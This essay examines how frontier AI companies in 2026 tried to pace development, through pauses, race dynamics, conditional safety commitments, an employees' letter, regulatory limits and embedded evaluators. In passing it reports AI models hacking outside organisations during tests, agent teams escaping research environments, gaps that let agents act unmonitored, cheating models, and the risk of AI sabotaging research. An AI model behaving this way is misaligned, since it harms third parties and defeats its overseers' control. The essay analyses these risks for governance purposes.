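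Amodei hoped that pacing would add a year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would fall short, since even the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about a third of a year. Amodei could still be right to call six weeks substantial, because customers may have to wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next large model even if dangerous AI arrives only days later. The delay may therefore hurt Anthropic's sales more than it slows dangerous AI. But if it barely slows research, Anthropic also loses very little of its lead.

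### The race to the top

Amodei expects one company's restraint to achieve more than a delay of days, because he thinks other companies will copy it. If a rival pauses for just as long, the leader keeps its whole lead.

Amodei describes how this "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses help society oversee the industry.

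Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but thinks candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could set an example from second place and do less to speed up the race.

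In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access. Within two days its rival OpenAI had promised to do the same, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

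OpenAI tried to set an example too. Altman said it now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. He hopes other laboratories will build on this approach and says pacing is well worth its downsides, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

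It is harder to find a company that slowed down because another had. OpenAI's summer pause came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause followed an incident in its own systems. Anthropic delayed its pretraining two months after that, for reasons Amodei described as proactive. Within hours, Altman and Brockman published a statement on limits to superintelligence but did not announce a delay of their own. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* adds that OpenAI had announced even more powerful models in the months after its pause.

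Companies have been quicker to follow each other in disclosing accidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on July 21. On July 30, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A disclosure embarrasses a company for a few days but doesn't delay its research, so the spread of disclosures is weak evidence that pauses will spread too.

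Some competitors may even speed up. When OpenAI announced its summer slowdown, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta may have had its own reasons for hurrying, but its pace in August was the opposite of what the Race to the Top predicts. Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, which is a much smaller step than holding back a model.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. This is evidence against the idea that investors will not tolerate any restraint. It is weaker evidence about how they would react to a long pause, because they may have judged, as Lifland did, that six weeks of delayed pretraining would hardly slow the company down. The price of a newly listed share can also move a lot in a day for other reasons.

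### Too little restraint, or too much

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is proposing to slow down to about 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström generously assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The six waits would still add only 84 days. At that rate, gaining a year would take 26 generations.

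Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He supports the proposal that the leading companies "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. In a recent debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it.

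The usual objection to slowing down alone is that a company that stops lets someone less careful take the lead. Amodei makes a version of this objection when he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China.

The objection applies to a pause that lasts longer than the lead. If A has a 12-week lead and pauses for six weeks, and B has not sped up, A still finishes first and nobody less careful has taken the lead. If A stops for good, B finishes about 12 weeks after A would have, and the result depends on how dangerous B is.

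Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if A builds the decisive system, 30% if B does, and 5% if A's example brings about a general slowdown. If A stops permanently, it reduces the risk only if the chance of a general slowdown is above 40%. If B is almost as careful as A, with a risk of 22%, a 12% chance is enough. So the two sides can share the same values and be equally afraid of AI, yet disagree about whether A should stop. One side may think the next company is much more reckless, or that a dramatic stop would persuade nobody.

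The difference in risk between Anthropic and OpenAI may well be small, since both have had models break into other organisations during tests. That makes a stop by either company easier to defend. Before stopping, a company whose nearest rival ignored safety would need much stronger grounds to expect others to follow.

Lifland's group also thinks Anthropic has done far too little. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. The group expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If that is right, any company that used its entire lead for safety work would still leave most of that work undone.

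### What the companies did with the time

A pause can also be useful because of the work people do during it. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September mainly to make its research environments harder to escape from. It had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and cut frontier training off from the live internet. The Brotli fix also helped people outside OpenAI, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

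Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Anthropic also shifted staff to security and monitoring during its delay, and Amodei says they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

These repairs keep protecting the company after training resumes, so a pause that delays dangerous AI by only a few days can still lower the risk. OpenAI's pause also kept its most capable models from training in a leaky environment while engineers repaired it. Companies could do much of this work without a pause by hiring more people, but the engineers who know the systems best are also in demand for research projects.

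Nearly all the work that the companies have described is on containment and monitoring. This work suits a pause of a few weeks, because engineers can list the weaknesses they find and fix them. Alignment work is less predictable, and six more weeks of it might produce a better idea or nothing at all. Christiano warns that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that no available remedy is reliable yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This requirement could delay a model for much longer than a security repair would, because nobody knows in advance when the evidence will be good enough.

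Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has used its time well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the repairs. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume training, and Amodei will decide whether Anthropic has made enough progress by January.

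AI companies also have difficulty knowing what standards their competitors follow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they increasingly have to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

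## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that fears being the only careful one can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. The promise lapses if the others race, so it avoids the main drawback of slowing down alone. It can also give rivals a reason to hold back, if they believe it. How much it achieves depends on what each company would do if it were sure the others would hold back.

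### Two games that people confuse

Suppose companies A and B each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows how good each outcome is for A in two versions of the game. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A | B | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

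In the assurance game, if p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when

4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

If each company is at least that confident in the other, both hold back and neither has a reason to stop.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. A then expects 2 + 3p from racing, which is more than the 4p it expects from not racing, for any possible p. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each.

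The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are easy to confuse because a company that holds back alone does worst in both. Axios calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat, but both of these things are also true in an assurance game.

In a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described a race to the bottom on safety, in which all would gain from cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In an assurance game, where each company does best by cooperating if the others do, that belief can be mistaken, and better information can correct it.

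Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the game. A company is more willing to hold back if it trusts its rivals more, gains more from joint restraint, loses less by holding back alone, gains less by racing alone, or expects a worse outcome if everyone races. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the confidence A needs from two thirds to one half.

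That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If A needs four rivals to hold back, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the level A needs.

In an assurance game, a promise to hold back has to be believable and little else. In a prisoner's dilemma, breaking the promise must also carry a penalty, because a company that fully trusts its rival still gains by racing. A 2-point penalty for racing against a rival that holds back lowers the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game.

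### Which game the companies are in

Public statements can't show which game the companies are in. In both games A is better off if B holds back, whatever A plans to do, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to call for restraint. The September calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Musk are therefore consistent with either game, and so is OpenAI's help with the wording of the employees' letter on pacing.

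A company's behavior would be better evidence if it had good reason to think its rivals had slowed down. In an assurance game it would then slow down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going. Meta's hurry during OpenAI's summer pause looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but a two-week pause by one competitor gave Meta little reason to think the others had slowed down.

It would also help to know what leaders privately think they would gain by racing alone. The more likely they think it is that the first company with automated research will lose control of it, the less they will value being first. Similarly, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in an assurance game only when racing is dangerous enough.

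The companies may have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A will race too once it realises this. A could find out whether B will race, without giving up much, by holding back for a week or two, proving that it has done so, and seeing whether B does the same before committing to anything longer.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

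In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." In the race models, this would remove much of the danger, because a leader can take every precaution if nobody is trying to overtake it.

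OpenAI would decide for itself whether the trigger had been met, including whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. If it gave Anthropic a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and itself 65%, it could say Anthropic was not going to get there first. Two companies that each believe they are ahead could both make this promise and never have to act on it. The Charter also doesn't define assistance. OpenAI could lend safety researchers, which would make the leader more careful, or computing power, which might mostly make it faster.

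OpenAI long treated the clause as important. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The promise probably no longer guides the company. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* and mentioned neither the clause nor the Charter. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could include a joint pause, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to help anyone else finish first. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside. That June, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as its guide in a policy agenda.

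But Altman did not explicitly withdraw the clause, and OpenAI kept the Charter on its website after the new principles came out. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, so his silence about the clause is odd. By late 2026, someone who thought Anthropic was in the lead and expected AGI by 2028 could have argued that the clause's condition had been met, but OpenAI has continued to compete.

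### Clauses about careless rivals

The companies' safety frameworks deal with the opposite case, a rival that takes too little care. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in an area if another frontier developer produces a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then:

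- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change in public;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI announced the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes a rival that releases a risky system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, which is much harder for outsiders to confirm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

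The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds when others already exist. In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's reviewers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release can therefore affect what OpenAI considers safe enough even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

Google reasons similarly. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's protection is worth much less if others don't have it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept security for its model weights that only matches what others apply to comparable models, whereas OpenAI has to keep stronger safeguards than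 the careless rival.

Google mentions rivals' public models when it discusses safeguards against misuse, but not when it discusses safeguards for models that can automate AI research. Treating the two differently makes sense. A criminal whom Google's model refuses can turn to a rival's unprotected model, so a strict refusal prevents less harm than it would if rivals' models were protected too. But an AI that escapes Google's control does damage whether or not another company has also lost control of one, so rivals' weak safeguards don't justify Google weakening its own.

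### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic's first promise was close to unconditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

Even this promise had an exception for rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced how it grew.

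| Version | Duty to pause | Exception or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Yes, if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Yes, if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
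| February 2026 onwards | No general duty | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |

The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant cited an earlier description of such policies, in which a developer would delay "if needed". The participant argued that it would be strange if that phrase had carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying".

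In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

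Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The July 2026 version keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

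In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary to do so.

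Neither duty applies if the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless or secretive, the situation in which the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

The second duty is roughly what a company in an assurance game would promise, and it shares a weakness with such promises. If A and B both adopt it, and neither has yet shown the other a strong safety argument, neither has to delay, so both can race without breaking their promises. To avoid this, one of them has to produce evidence first, without knowing whether the other will follow.

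Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy. They thought that dropping the duty to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they pointed out that a pause would have been a strong warning to everyone else. They came to see the policy more favourably because Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not fulfil. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that outsiders were harsher, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

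When Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Within the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for a few weeks. Short pauses were therefore possible without a duty, and the old duty might have been bearable if it had only ever required short ones. But it had no time limit, and Anthropic could not know how long adequate safeguards would take.

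### How restraint can unravel

A company is most likely to break an unconditional promise when keeping it requires the greatest sacrifice, and breaking it damages trust in other promises. A promise that lapses when a rival misbehaves is easier to keep, but one careless company can then lead all the others to lower their standards.

In this hypothetical example, three companies have models that refuse most requests for help with serious crimes. Each has promised to weaken its safeguards only in response to a less careful rival, and to stay more protective than that rival. The percentages are invented and show the share of dangerous requests that each company blocks.

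| Event | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| C breaks its promise to release a model sooner | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| B responds and stays above C | 99% | 85% | 80% |
| A responds and stays above B | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| C cuts its safeguards again to regain its advantage | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| B and A respond again | 70% | 65% | 60% |

A now lets through 30% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. Only C broke its promise. A and B each stayed more protective than the company it was responding to, as OpenAI's framework requires.

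OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but whether it does depends on how a company calculates the added risk. B can argue that criminals already have C's model, so weakening B's safeguards adds almost nothing. A can then say the same about B and C. Each change looks small compared with the existing danger, and nobody is responsible for the total. A's argument is also weaker than it looks if its model is more capable than C's, because A would then give criminals something they could not get elsewhere.

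The chain is hypothetical, and in 2026 OpenAI did the opposite. After the Hugging Face attack, it applied tougher safeguards when scaling up the later stages of training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But Williams and Freund worry about a related chain, in which other companies weaken their written commitments because Anthropic weakened its own. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it.

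A fixed minimum would limit the fall. If all three companies had promised never to block less than 95%, whatever the others did, C's cut could have pulled A and B down only to 95%. Anthropic's current policy combines the two kinds of promise. The company commits to keeping at least its present protections against misuse for known types of chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and makes some stronger measures depend on what they do. A minimum has to be easy enough to keep under pressure, so it will usually be lower than safety experts would like.

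A promise should also include a rule for restoring safeguards. OpenAI's clause lets it reduce its safeguards when a rival is careless but doesn't require it to restore them when the rival improves. Without such a rule, one company's temporary lapse can lower standards permanently.

### What makes a promise credible

Rivals can rely on a promise more easily if they can see for themselves when it applies. They can see when a developer releases a model, but not when a model begins to automate research. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research in February 2026 and revised it in April and July, while its models were getting close to it. It gave reasons for the changes, and the threshold is hard to define, but a competitor would still hesitate to risk its lead by relying on a threshold that the other side can rewrite.

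OpenAI's framework has had similar trouble. In 2025, the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, citing the 2025 framework.

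Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are monthly, A and B have agreed to hold back for a year, and A will race as soon as it discovers that B is racing. If B keeps its word, it earns 4 a month, or 48 in all. If it cheats from the start, it earns 5 a month until A notices and 2 a month afterwards. That comes to 36 if A notices after four months and 51 if A notices after nine. B earns more by cheating only if A takes more than eight months to notice. Eight months is within the range Kokotajlo gave when he guessed that companies typically keep a new capability to themselves for 3 to 9 months.

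B can gain even more by cheating near the end, when A has no time left to respond. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest just before the decisive milestone, so a promise covering that period needs a penalty that would still harm B after the race is over.

False alarms are dangerous too. If A has a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that B has cheated, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 46%. If B is just as likely to be wrong about A, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake rises to 71%. A promise that ends for good at the first suspicion would then probably collapse within a year, even if both companies kept it. The companies could reduce this risk by giving notice before they respond and allowing time for an explanation. But the notice also gives a company that really is cheating more time, so a good arrangement needs checks that are quick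 and accurate.

Outside checks help with both problems. Anthropic's rules for external reviews of its risk reports bar reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see the report almost unredacted, have 30 days to comment, and can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The policy requires a review only in limited circumstances, but a trust that oversees the company can now ask for one at any time. The reviews also cover only Anthropic. To know whether its promise to match careful rivals applies, Anthropic needs equally good evidence about those rivals. Embedded evaluators at every company could supply it.

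Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 to look for signs of misalignment. Felstead recommends more joint testing, along with sharing safety methods and information about incidents. In assurance-game terms, this work builds trust before any company has to risk a pause. Askell and her co-authors also recommend joint research and opening more of AI development to outside oversight. They want companies to correct exaggerated beliefs about how determined their rivals are to race.

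Finally, a company has to face consequences for breaking the promise. At present the main consequence is damage to its reputation, which is uncertain. Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, and need not publish the new version before the day it takes effect. Advance notice would at least give employees, customers and rivals time to object.

Money already spent is better evidence of a company's caution than a statement. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably choose something cheaper. But the expense shows only that OpenAI is careful now, and the company could switch the monitoring off if a competitor pulled ahead. Ruling that out would require a penalty that neither OpenAI nor any of its competitors could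 cancel alone.

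## A common pace for companies, by agreement or by law

A penalty that no company can cancel has to come from outside the industry, most obviously a government. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow every developer at once.

### The employees' letter

An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Of the first day's signatures, 867 were named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at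 Google DeepMind.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz found only SpaceX conspicuously missing.

The signatories argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support, not to pause (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,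 OpenAI, and Meta*).

People with different views could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. The number of signatures indicates wide support for preparing, but does not measure how many employees would support a slowdown today.

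Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. It opens by stating that AI could make the future dramatically better, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the letter's reasons for buying time, could contain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

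The vagueness caused another problem. Tim Fist, whose work on pacing came up earlier, noted that the letter didn't say what an intervention would look like or give legislators conclusive evidence of the danger. A reader of Mowshowitz's post added that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, but this one was meant to change the policy of a government that doesn't want to give international bodies control over AI.

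### Three proposals for a limit

By the end of November, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had made more specific proposals. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His five principles for legislation followed on November 30. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that they would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to:

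- assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents;
- submit models to tests by a government agency or licensed third parties, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security;
- give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's;
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work;
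- make safety improvements to match a model's capabilities once it passes certain thresholds.

Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could extend the wait. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. He prefers them to limits on computing power. He also wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

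Pachocki proposes that developers set a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit. By then, Pachocki also wants them to have agreed on how to test the new models and how to probe one another's safety cases for weaknesses. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set neither a first limit nor a date.

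Altman and Brockman want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that people might lose control of an AI far beyond their understanding even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with proof that they can monitor the model.

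| | Amodei | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the limit covers | Use of much more capable models to build their successors, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | Progress beyond an agreed level of perplexity and other measures | How far AI exceeds people, and progress past successive thresholds |
| Who sets it | A government agency, under a law | Developers together | Developers through common standards, with society deciding how far AI should go |
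| Who checks | Embedded evaluators, and official or licensed testers | Not specified | Not specified |
| When work can continue | After the wait, or once safety has caught up | Once developers reach the monitoring milestone | Once a developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |
| Consequence of a breach | Regulators can block training, internal use or release | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei's proposal has an answer in every row. Altman called his own a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). OpenAI was more definite about this three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) suggested that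 developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by an international authority that could inspect and audit them.

The limits would also affect the race differently. Suppose company A is 12 weeks ahead of company B. If both have to wait 60 days before using each new model in research, both lose about the same amount of time and A stays ahead. If they have agreed not to cross a line, A reaches it first and stops. If the monitoring milestone then takes another 20 weeks, B reaches the line after 12 weeks, and eight weeks later both can start again from the same place. In Armstrong's model, two teams that are exactly level and know it take no precautions. Developers would therefore need to agree on the second line before they lifted the first.

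Altman and Brockman's limit also has a measurement problem. They call perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ, but it compares models with each other and doesn't show how far any of them has surpassed people.

### Embedded evaluators

Each of these limits depends on someone who can see what a company is doing before it releases a model. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would report incidents, check whether a company follows its safety practices, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

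Karpf replies that those supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, and if the company's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on those backers. He thinks the result would resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than modern bank supervision. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

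METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 support part of this criticism. Anthropic controlled what inside information METR could publish, and no finding obliged the company to stop anything. But the reviews also show that an evaluator without legal power can publicly contradict the company it reviews.

Anthropic had proposed a partial remedy earlier in the year. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework for legislation would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the companies they evaluate. A separate system would rate evaluators and assign them, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient evaluator. A harsh evaluator would then have less reason to fear losing work. The framework also included civil penalties for false statements.

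Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but suspects that a determined company could satisfy any legal definition of one on paper alone. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law and maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy separately. Evaluators can help by comparing such documents with what employees do, but this requires full access, which companies have so far hesitated to give.

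### Four ways to slow companies down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared about a week after the employees' letter and describes some of the tools the signatories had asked for. The group calls its proposals tentative and assumes the US government would enforce them through auditors with extensive access to the companies.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Companies could still earn money but couldn't train new models. However, they might generate large amounts of training data before the pause began, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently. The group therefore considers the pause a stopgap until something better is ready.

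A longer-lasting rule would ration computing power. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of it for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. A company with 100,000 chips that now uses 60,000 for capability research could then use no more than 5,000 for it.

A company could cheat by selling computing power to a friendly firm that uses it to generate training data and then sends the data back. It could also train its next model on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and have auditors check that the customers are real.

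Safety research is harder to define, because much of it also improves capabilities. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing for capability research would then be paying for work its competitors could use. But researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5% and allowing some exceptions, then raising the share once the rules work.

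Even if no company cheats, rationing by a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The extra time would be most valuable later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with alignment.

The next option, which does better on this point, is to let companies use AI in their research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. That wait is at least three times as long as the one Amodei proposes. The rule would slow progress most if each new model greatly sped up research, and very little if AI turned out not to help much, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. If a company sold its new models during the wait, the public would have them before the company's researchers could use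 them to build the next ones. Kokotajlo fears the reverse, where companies use new models internally and in secret.

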